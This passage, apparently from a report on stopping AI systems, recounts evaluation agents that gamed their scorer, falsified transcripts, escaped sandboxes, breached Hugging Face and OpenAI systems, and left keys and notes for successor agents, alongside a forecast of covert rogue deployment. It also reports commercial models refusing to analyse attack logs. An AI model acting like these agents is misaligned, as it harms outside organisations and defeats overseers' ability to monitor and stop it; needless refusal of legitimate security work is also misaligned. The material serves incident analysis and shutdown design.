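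The agents kept their administrator control for another week, until their traffic overloaded the package service late on 4 July. The outage led to a proper investigation. On 5 July OpenAI took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July it started a rebuilt version with the known weakness fixed and notified JFrog, which makes the software. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect.

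At first this seemed to work. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The earliest agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC that evening. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached a public website through the rebuilt service, and that afternoon they had a message board again, set up by a different mechanism. The shutdown had kept them off the internet for about two days, and the evaluations were not running for much of that time.

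### What the July 5 shutdown left in place

OpenAI had closed one route and erased the messages, but it restarted the same model on the same tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators estimate, according to METR, that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget has a lot of time to look for alternatives. Agents that OpenAI allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

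Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to hide that they had skipped the task. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by simply submitting their flags.

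*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that, from the agent's point of view, the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. METR's evidence supports this. METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many agents recognised that they should not be attacking Hugging Face. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

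Erasing the board also could not undo the changes that training had made to the model before the shutdown. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of that training to 11 June, when the old board was still in use and the model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model.

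The way the new board began supports this explanation. The agent that started the main board on the evening of 8 July did not know that other agents had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier. Agents had therefore come up with the idea at least twice in one day, which suggests that closing either board would have led to another, because the agents would still have had a reason and an opportunity to build one.

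### Hugging Face cuts off an unknown intruder

On 10 July, agents obtained Hugging Face users' credentials, and from the next day they used these credentials to get into the company's production systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of a server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

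The attack was shrinking before Hugging Face stopped it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* cites Hugging Face's reconstruction, which counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. One reason is that a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped running simultaneously at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together.

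The eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all gone by early that morning. Their exit was close to an accidental experiment in stopping a group by removing its leaders, and it only partly worked. That afternoon, the remaining agents collected more credentials from servers in four cloud regions. They downloaded Hugging Face's source code shortly before one in the morning on 13 July, almost a day after the mass exit. They did not need the coordinators for this because the credentials and tools that agents had shared were still on the board.

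Hugging Face cut the intruder off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the weaknesses, removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and replaced a wider set of credentials as a precaution. It also asked Modal, a cloud provider, to lock the agents out of a customer's system that they were using as a base. Hugging Face did all this without knowing which model it was dealing with, or whose. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and the commercial AI models it tried first refused to help because the logs were full of attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

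METR's examples of how the remaining agents reacted are surprisingly mild. One agent thought the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another found that a credential had expired and considered making a new one, but also waited. A third told the message board that its credential no longer worked. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that earlier in the intrusion, the agent had changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. The later reactions may have been milder because Hugging Face now removed credentials, footholds and the outside base together, though the loss of so many capable agents the day before must have helped. METR gives only a few examples, so they don't show how most agents responded.

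The cut protected Hugging Face but did not affect the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers. On the same day, agents took administrator control of OpenAI's rebuilt package service, and by 19 July they were moving through its research network. *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* (Tom's Hardware), citing Reuters, reports that the attacker was not identified for about a week. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

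The argument for coarse shutdown assumes that the people who notice the harm also control the machines. In this case, Hugging Face could see the harm but could only cut off access to its own systems. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know it needed to.

### OpenAI shuts down the model

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. One agent captured the flag for its task at 17:34.

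That day was a Sunday. The ignored alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, OpenAI took the package service offline on a Sunday, and the worst of the attack on Hugging Face fell on a weekend. The timing may be a coincidence, but agents work through weekends, when many responders are off. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six groups of processes that the model had created, disabled 311 repositories in the package service that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. During the day they blocked ExploitGym from running. They also blocked outbound network access from every sandbox in the research environment and cut the sandboxes off from the package service, which OpenAI later removed from that environment. OpenAI began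 rebuilding the compromised cluster from scratch.

OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until 20 July. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because its intruder had used them.

Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July staff reported that every workload using that family of research models had stopped, and OpenAI locked the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint, a saved version from the same family, still handling a small amount of traffic. Nothing suggests that this checkpoint was hiding. Although OpenAI owned the machines and had put the whole company to work on the problem,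 it took ten days to find every place where the model was running.

The three interventions differed mainly in how much they left alone:

| | OpenAI, 5–6 July | Hugging Face, 13 July | OpenAI, 19–29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Some runs paused, cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July | Still running at OpenAI | Stopped |
| Route to the internet | One closed, another found by 8 July | Still open at OpenAI | Closed for all research sandboxes |
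| Stored messages and keys | Messages erased | Still stored at OpenAI | Repositories disabled, cluster rebuilt |
| Tasks | Unchanged | Unchanged | Blocked from running |
| Model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weights locked, training and use ended |

The last shutdown held because it did not depend on finding every weakness in the package service. Agents cannot look for another route if their model isn't running, and nobody can restart the evaluation by accident if the system blocks it from launching. By the time METR's investigators asked to query the research model, it was encrypted and unavailable even to OpenAI's researchers. METR could read what the model had written but could not run new experiments on it, which made the incident harder to understand.

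The shutdown did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part. It remained in public use, where OpenAI relies on safeguards that it had switched off for the evaluation. Customers did not lose access to any product, because the research model had never been one. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

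METR had judged in the spring that agents could not keep a significant rogue deployment running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. The late July response is consistent with that judgment. But agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before the effort began, and a company other than their owner had suffered most of the harm.

### Activity that outlived the agents

On 19 July, in a separate evaluation run, agents based on a different OpenAI model searched the package service's storage. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator control. The new agents could continue the earlier agents' work even if the earlier agents were no longer running.

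If OpenAI had stopped every agent on 18 July and started new ones the next morning, the new agents would have found the same files in the same place. Cutting off compute leaves files behind, and here those files were enough for the activity to resume. The responders therefore had to clear out much more than running processes. Agents had also stored files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI had to preserve as evidence and then remove.

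Some agents deliberately passed information on to their successors. The agent that started the main message board was running low on budget when a new agent with the same task and far more budget introduced itself. The older agent sent the new one its notes, and the new agent later assigned work to hundreds of others. METR also mentions a later wave of agents that rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the first wave's system for proving who had written a message.

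Tom's Hardware claimed in its headline that the agent had left "escape plans for future models". That makes the agents sound more like Nina than the evidence supports. The notes METR describes were mostly about cheating the scorer, and OpenAI describes the keys recovered on 19 July simply as material left over from earlier activity. The motive makes little difference to whoever has to stop the agents, because a key left behind by accident still works.

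### How far these agents were reactive

Nearly all the deception METR found was aimed at the automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents in its records showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason was always to fool the scorer. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and then only weakly. They often dodged automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step, and METR calls these efforts "fairly myopic". OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

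The agents behaved reactively. METR and OpenAI describe them as focused on their scores. An agent that expected a shutdown could have done a great deal to prepare for it with administrator control of the package service and a week before anyone intervened.

There were exceptions. One agent considered keeping a method off the message board until it had finished using it, to avoid a "swarm and service patch". METR thinks it unlikely that anyone would have fixed the weakness in time to affect that agent, but the agent was predicting how people might respond and considering how to delay them. Other agents wrote harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious submissions to Hugging Face. These were only a handful of cases among 1,200 agents, but they matter because the agents shared what they learned. The methods for falsifying records spread from a few inventors to nearly a hundred others within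 days, so if one agent had worked out how to survive a shutdown, the rest could have copied it.

The agents did prepare for one kind of interruption. Their sandboxes sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased recent work and the agent's memory of it. On 9 July one agent asked on the board whether others had seen this happen. Agents then began backing up their notes on the board, and later built automatic logs of when each reset happened. They also tried to predict the next wave of resets, with little success. Large waves around midnight on 10–11 July surprised them, and one agent persuaded others to hurry ahead of a wave that did not come.

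These resets were not attempts by people to stop the agents, and many agents wanted them because they hoped a reset would make their tasks easier. One agent volunteered to provoke a reset, and its record ends right after that. The backups still resemble Nina's spare phone, because the agents were preparing for something that kept happening and made them lose work. Nobody at OpenAI had yet regularly stopped their runs. If staff had done so every few days, the agents might well have started preparing for that too. In a sense they already had, because notes saved on a shared service survive a deliberate compute cut as well as a crash.

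The agents also gave less weight to their own survival than Omohundro's chess robot does. They expected their runs to end when they submitted an answer. Some ran experiments that could help only the other agents, at the risk of ending their own runs early and failing their own tasks. One reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent like that is easy to switch off and has little reason to resist, but it also spends its last hours passing its findings to the others, which makes the group's work harder to end.

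The agents had made few preparations against being stopped by people, as the first of the six premises requires. The second premise still failed, because people did not find the agents where they had left them. The agents' search for a better score had taken them into Hugging Face, a Modal customer's system and the administration of OpenAI's network.

### What the investigators could see

METR's conclusions about concealment rest on a short, narrow investigation by three people who spent six days at OpenAI. Nearly all the records they examined date from 7 to 13 July, so they did not study the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents with that access have more to conceal and more opportunity to do so. The public has only OpenAI's account of its own failure that week, which METR did not see before publication and was not tasked with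 checking.

The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's response, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR had included the last two in its own proposal for investigations of this kind.

The three investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of their write-ups did not make clear that a disguised submission to Hugging Face was deceptive. METR found no case in which they lied, but it is not confident that it would have noticed.

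METR believes its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Resets had wiped some of the rest. OpenAI's copy of the board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained the access needed to alter it, though METR thinks it unlikely that they did. The missing records matter little for findings such as the number of agents involved, but more for the finding that agents seldom tried to hide from people, because an agent that succeeded in hiding would have left little for METR to find.

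OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. It removed details of how the research model was trained and how often the resets occurred. METR took no payment and says its text notes every case where OpenAI removed something important to its conclusions. Overall, METR's account is the best evidence available of what a large group of capable agents does when nobody is watching, and it is strongest on what the agents were trying to achieve.

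### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, published her personal view at the end of August. She thinks the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or plan for the long term, but easily could have done so if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of the scorer. She felt the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover that would begin with the takeover of an AI company.

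Her more specific forecast is more useful than "halfway", which can't be measured on any scale. She expects that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. The six months apply only to this first step. In the later steps she describes, the agents compromise the company's monitoring, draw newer models into the group, and gain power as the company hands over more of its work to AI.

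The falsified transcripts support her first claim. The agents falsified entries to deceive a scorer, but those entries ended up in the records METR's investigators were reading. An agent trying to deceive people could use the same methods.

However, these agents wrote openly about their deceptions in their reasoning, and METR found no sign that they tried to falsify that reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it after studying the incident. It also assumes that the monitor is switched on, and in July OpenAI already had such monitors but was not running them on this evaluation.

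A covert deployment would be much harder to shut down than the July agents were, mainly because people would have to notice it first. OpenAI's final response started with an alert from a security monitoring tool. Less than three hours later, agents were reading credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool.

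## Knight Capital's trading software and the cost of stopping late

The trading software of Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, could not look ahead, whereas OpenAI's agents did so a little, at least when they backed up their notes. Knight's software ran on eight servers that the firm controlled, made no copies of itself and could not resist being disconnected. It still lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The case shows that stopping software late can cost a great deal of money, even without the complications that a capable agent would add.

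The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated Knight, and the company settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began in 2003.

### One missed server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An older feature of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the count reached the size of the order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after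 the change.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once activated it. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

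From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled", before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The first came 89 minutes before the unwanted trading began, when fixing the eighth server would have cost almost nothing.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that those orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 companies.

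When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected several kinds of trade. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That left Power Peg active on those servers too, and they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

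Most engineers would have tried something similar, since undoing the latest change is a sensible first response when a system fails on the day of an update, but here the latest change was the part that worked. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the cause. However, Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC found that it had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

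### What an earlier stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes works out at

$460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10.2 million a minute

If Knight had lost money at a constant rate, stopping the software 35 seconds after the open would have limited the loss to about $6 million and saved $454 million. Stopping it after 30 minutes, when Knight had already lost $307 million, would have saved $153 million, or a third of the total. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013), which is what the software lost every 70 seconds at the average rate.

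Knight probably did not lose money at a constant rate. Removing the new code from seven servers caused Power Peg to process more customer orders, so the losses probably grew faster after that. Large positions are also harder to sell than small ones without pushing the price down. Both effects would put more of the loss towards the end, so an early stop would probably have saved even more than these figures indicate.

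Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total positions in the account where the unmatched trades collected. The limit could have triggered an automatic stop, but Knight had not connected it to the router, and nothing happened when the account exceeded it. By the end of the 45 minutes the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so at a constant rate they would have passed $2 million in under a second. One trading group at Knight did have strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight's reviews of its controls had never considered that the router might malfunction.

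### Ending an activity and undoing it

Knight finally stopped the orders for good. The software was recoverable in the narrow sense of the word, but Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had never meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, often without owning them or arranging to borrow them. Knight lost the $460 million on these positions.

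Stopping the software could not undo its effects on people outside the firm either. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Other investors trading those shares got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have. Similarly, if Tom has already spent £200 on his game when a parent takes his phone away, he can't spend any more, but he doesn't get the £200 back.

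*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents under test. A shutdown can stop only what the people running the test still control. It cannot necessarily reverse changes to another organisation's systems or retrieve information that has already been sent out. Programs the agent started may also keep running. Stopping the agent can set off new activity if another program monitors the agent's regular signal and starts a task when that signal ends.

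Lu proposes keeping a record of everything each agent starts or delegates, stored where the agents cannot reach it. A shutdown can then cancel all of it, and a separate check can confirm that nothing is still running. In an emergency, the check comes after the shutdown to avoid delaying it. If the records are incomplete, people may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping everything, even when complete records would have allowed a targeted shutdown.

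How late an agent can be stopped without serious harm depends largely on whether someone can repair what it does in the meantime. An agent that fills a folder with useless files for 45 minutes wastes some storage. If it spends that time sending payments or publishing customers' medical records, stopping it does not undo the payments already sent or the disclosures already made.

### The four parts of the delay

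The time between the start of the trouble and its end has four parts, which correspond to the stages of intervention that Sienicki and Sienicki describe:

delay = detection + diagnosis + decision + execution

Detection lasts until somebody notices that something is wrong. At Knight this was quick because senior staff saw the positions at the open, and it could have happened well before then if anyone had read the emails. Diagnosis means working out which system is at fault and why. Knight's staff were still attempting this while the router sent millions of orders, and their mistaken diagnosis made the problem worse. Decision means settling whether a stop is justified and who should order it. Knight had no procedure for this. Execution runs from the order to stop until the activity ends, and it should not take long for a router on a known set of servers.

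When an agent does not anticipate a shutdown, people save the most time in execution, when they carry out the shutdown. They do not have to search for hidden copies or find out who gave the agent a spare password, and a single disconnection may be enough. But execution is often already the shortest part of the delay, so the saving may be small. A reactive agent can also reduce that saving by working around the first disconnection, which Knight's software could not do.

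The gains in detection are less certain. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an Axios report, describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in every run and consistently caught only eight. An agent that makes no effort to hide should be easier to catch than a specially designed attack. But Knight's staff missed the fault even though the system sent them 97 emails about it.

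Diagnosis is easier if the agent has not falsified its records or laid a false trail. But records can be hard to interpret even when nobody has tampered with them, as with the account that confused Knight's staff. The decision to stop the system benefits least, because somebody still has to be awake, have the authority to stop it and accept the consequences, whether or not the agent plans ahead.

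Coarse shutdown needs less diagnosis than a targeted stop. Knight's staff could have disconnected all eight servers without knowing which one was at fault, as long as they knew the fault was among them. The router carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a full disconnection would also have held up ordinary customers' orders. It would still have been worthwhile, because Knight was losing $10 million a minute.

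### OpenAI's 35-second halt

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs on its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training run or an evaluation, Control Room gives it an identification number. The job must send this number with every request for output from a model, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once somebody orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the job's requests fail.

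Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop. This delay occurs because the software caches recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room itself breaks down, all requests fail, so the work stops rather than continuing unsupervised. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says it already has other systems that can take the models customers use offline.

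OpenAI built the check into the software that runs the models rather than into the code for each job, because researchers write that code themselves and often change it. This placement also suits the problem of stopping a reactive agent, which cannot look for a workaround without output from its model.

Control Room works more like credential revocation than a compute cut. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the agent started before losing access could therefore continue without the agent, as Lu warns. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, or figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm.

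The 35 seconds cover only the shutdown itself. They start from "a decision to intervene", according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026). If its staff had taken 40 minutes to decide, Knight would have saved about $45 million of the $460 million with such a system. To save $454 million, somebody or something would have had to order the shutdown the moment the market opened.

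### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) addresses the earlier parts of the delay. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

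Before the rule, responders who could not explain an alert had a reason to leave the job running while they investigated, much as Knight's staff did. Now they must pause the job within half an hour if they still cannot explain the alert, and they can continue the diagnosis afterwards. The drawback is that OpenAI will sometimes pause harmless work, and a mistaken stop can be seriously disruptive when many other people depend on the system.

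The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered all tool use by OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a lot, but being able to shut a system down quickly is of little use if its operators don't know that they need to.

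A case from September shows that a run can continue long after a monitor flags it. An agent in training gained access to an outside chatbot service. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

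Detection worked well in that case, and a fast execution system would have made little difference, since 35 seconds is less than half of one per cent of two and a half hours. Nearly all the delay came from a failed automatic stop followed by human indecision. The delay happened after OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule. If the alert was severe, as the plan for an automatic stop suggests, responders exceeded the limit by about two hours. OpenAI said it was fixing the gaps, and Control Room now lets its monitoring system terminate a job directly. Axios reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove people from the decision.

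Even if everyone follows the rule, it allows up to 30 minutes for an alert and 30 more for a decision, and Knight's software did all its damage in 45 minutes. An hour would have been quick enough to stop the attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in OpenAI's replay of that incident, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. If responders had then taken half an hour to decide, they would still have had over 29 hours to spare, although in July they took five and a half hours just to start stopping the runs.

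A company can also make a delay safer by limiting what an agent can do before anybody reacts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should run with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. If that isolation holds, the effects of an hour of misbehaviour stay on machines that OpenAI can wipe. For Knight, the equivalent would have been a firm-wide cap on the value of orders sent to the market. Such limits are harder to apply to agents in ordinary use, which usually need outside access to be useful.

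### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

OpenAI and Knight both eventually stopped their systems. In a much larger set of cases, Perez reports no stop in roughly 80% of incidents. The study began with about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded each report separately, using rules Perez had fixed in advance. The final analysis included 1,213 incidents.

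When people could have stopped a system but didn't, the models also coded what was missing. In cases of informational, economic and social harm, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal authority, because somebody had the practical means to intervene but nobody clearly had the right to. Cases of physical harm were more like those involving agentic systems, where people mostly lacked the technical means. The case for coarse shutdown assumes that people have both the means and the authority. In Perez's data they often lacked one of them, for reasons unrelated to an agent's foresight.

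Stops became more common as systems became more autonomous, perhaps because people watch autonomous machines more closely or notice sooner when one goes wrong. This is compatible with the finding that agentic systems lacked a technical off switch, because that finding covers only systems that nobody stopped.

The two models that coded the incidents can agree and both be wrong, particularly when a report is vague, even if the rules are fixed in advance. Many reports may not say how the incident ended, and an incident may have been stopped even if its report doesn't mention it. Incidents that somebody halted early are also under-reported. For both reasons, 80% is probably too high. The coding of what was missing is even less reliable, because it requires a judgement about a stop that never happened, in a system that outsiders may know little about.

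A count of stops also leaves out how long they took. Knight's software would count as stopped, although Knight lost $460 million first. If many of the remaining 20% were stopped similarly late, the share of incidents in which a stop prevented most of the harm would be well below 20%. The data therefore supports the modest conclusion that people often fail to stop harmful AI systems even when the systems do nothing to prevent it.

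### Laws that require a stop

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws and company frameworks, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None of the forty fully specifies who coordinates a stop, what evidence they must preserve and when the system may run again. The EU's AI Act comes closer than most. It requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, and that organisations using these systems suspend them in some circumstances. But it does not specify who may order the suspension or what evidence they need. Korea's emergency shutdown happens only when a government agency requests it.

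When Perez finished this version in early October 2026, no leading developer's safety framework provided for stopping a model that was already running. OpenAI's Control Room, announced five weeks later, fills part of that gap in practice, but a company can change its internal systems much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

Perez thinks existing institutions are reasonably good at stopping a system once the harm is visible, but worse at interrupting small harms before they add up and at stopping disasters that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to gather evidence. Knight's losses fit both descriptions, since they came from millions of small trades in less than an hour. The SEC issued its order more than 14 months later. Only the organisation running a system, or a mechanism it has already installed, can stop the system within minutes.

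The law already required such a mechanism before Knight's loss. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, required brokers to have controls that would block orders once they exceeded preset financial limits. Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, but its review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The department did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or notice that the main risk-monitoring tool could not block orders. In March 2012, five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate. The SEC's settlement with Knight was its first enforcement of the rule.

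## The Morris worm and software that spreads without planning

A worm is a program that runs on its own and sends complete working copies of itself to other computers. The Morris worm began spreading across the Internet on the evening of 2 November 1988, and by the next morning it was running at universities and laboratories all over the United States. Knight's staff could have listed all eight servers their router ran on, but nobody had a list of the machines running the worm. The worm could not learn or reason, let alone expect a shutdown, so it is a good test of the premise that a shutdown reaches every place where the software runs.

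*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives an hour-by-hour chronology. Spafford was a computer scientist at Purdue University and helped to fight the worm. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, interviewed officials, vendors and users for its report *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989).

The Internet of 1988 linked about 60,000 computers in more than 500 networks, and researchers were its main users. No organisation managed all of it. Each site looked after its own machines, often with a researcher doing the job part-time.

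### How far the worm spread

Somebody ran the worm at Cornell University at about 5 p.m. Eastern time, possibly as a last test. About an hour later it was on a computer at MIT. The later court case established that its author released it from that computer. It reached Stanford by 9 p.m. and Berkeley soon after 10. Before midnight it was also at Princeton, Dartmouth and an Army laboratory. It ran on only two types of computer, and it got in through flaws in common programs, weak passwords and a feature that let users move between trusted machines without logging in again.

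Press reports put the number of infected computers at about 6,000. According to GAO, that figure reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT, which somebody then applied to the 60,000 computers on the Internet. But other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in twelve hours and infected nothing, because none of the machines it attacked was susceptible. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines in one centre and found that the worm had infected between a third and a half of them.

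A Harvard researcher who asked users over the Internet estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected. Spafford's estimate is less than 5% of computers, or under 3,000, which fits the Harvard range better than the press figure. No official count exists, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. The people fighting the worm therefore could not tell whether they had removed half of the copies or nearly all.

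### What disconnection did

Once they noticed the worm, many sites disconnected all but one or two computers from the Internet, keeping those online to exchange news and study the worm. At 11:30 a.m. on 3 November the Defense Communications Agency blocked the mail links between Arpanet, a research network, and Milnet, an unclassified military one. The worm had infected the Army laboratory almost twelve hours earlier. The agency restored the links at 11 a.m. the next day.

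Disconnecting a site protected it from new infections, but also cut it off from the instructions for removing the worm, which were sent over the same network. According to GAO's summary, the agency said that disconnection worked in the short run but impeded communication about fixes. Similarly, if Tom's school emails parents to explain which setting blocks the game, a parent who has switched off the router will not get the email.

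At 2:38 a.m. on 3 November, Peter Yee at Berkeley told a mailing list, "We are under attack." At 3:34 an anonymous message to the same list gave three short steps for stopping the worm, but overloaded machines and networks delayed the message for well over 24 hours. Shortly before six, Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent another warning with a first patch. At 7:30 Spafford found the machines at Purdue too busy running copies of the worm for him to read Bostic's message. He thought the problem was a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. He read the message at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom had not heard about the worm until then. His message reached the University of Maryland at nine that evening, almost 13 hours later.

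Neither account separates the delay caused by disconnection from the delay the worm caused by overloading machines. Both delays would have mattered less if sites had been able to reach each other another way. Some people used telephones and fax machines, and somebody at MIT phoned Berkeley to explain one of the flaws, but there was no agreed list of whom to call. Spafford points out that the open network helped defeat the worm as well as spread it, because experts around the country could exchange code and findings even with parts of the network cut off.

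It also took longer to reconnect than to disconnect. Most machines were back by Tuesday 8 November, but some sites were still offline more than three weeks after the incident because people there doubted the network was secure. On 29 November an intruder broke into a Milnet computer from Arpanet, and the links between the two networks were cut again. The Defense Communications Agency called the disconnection a "test", which added to 48 hours of confusion and rumour.

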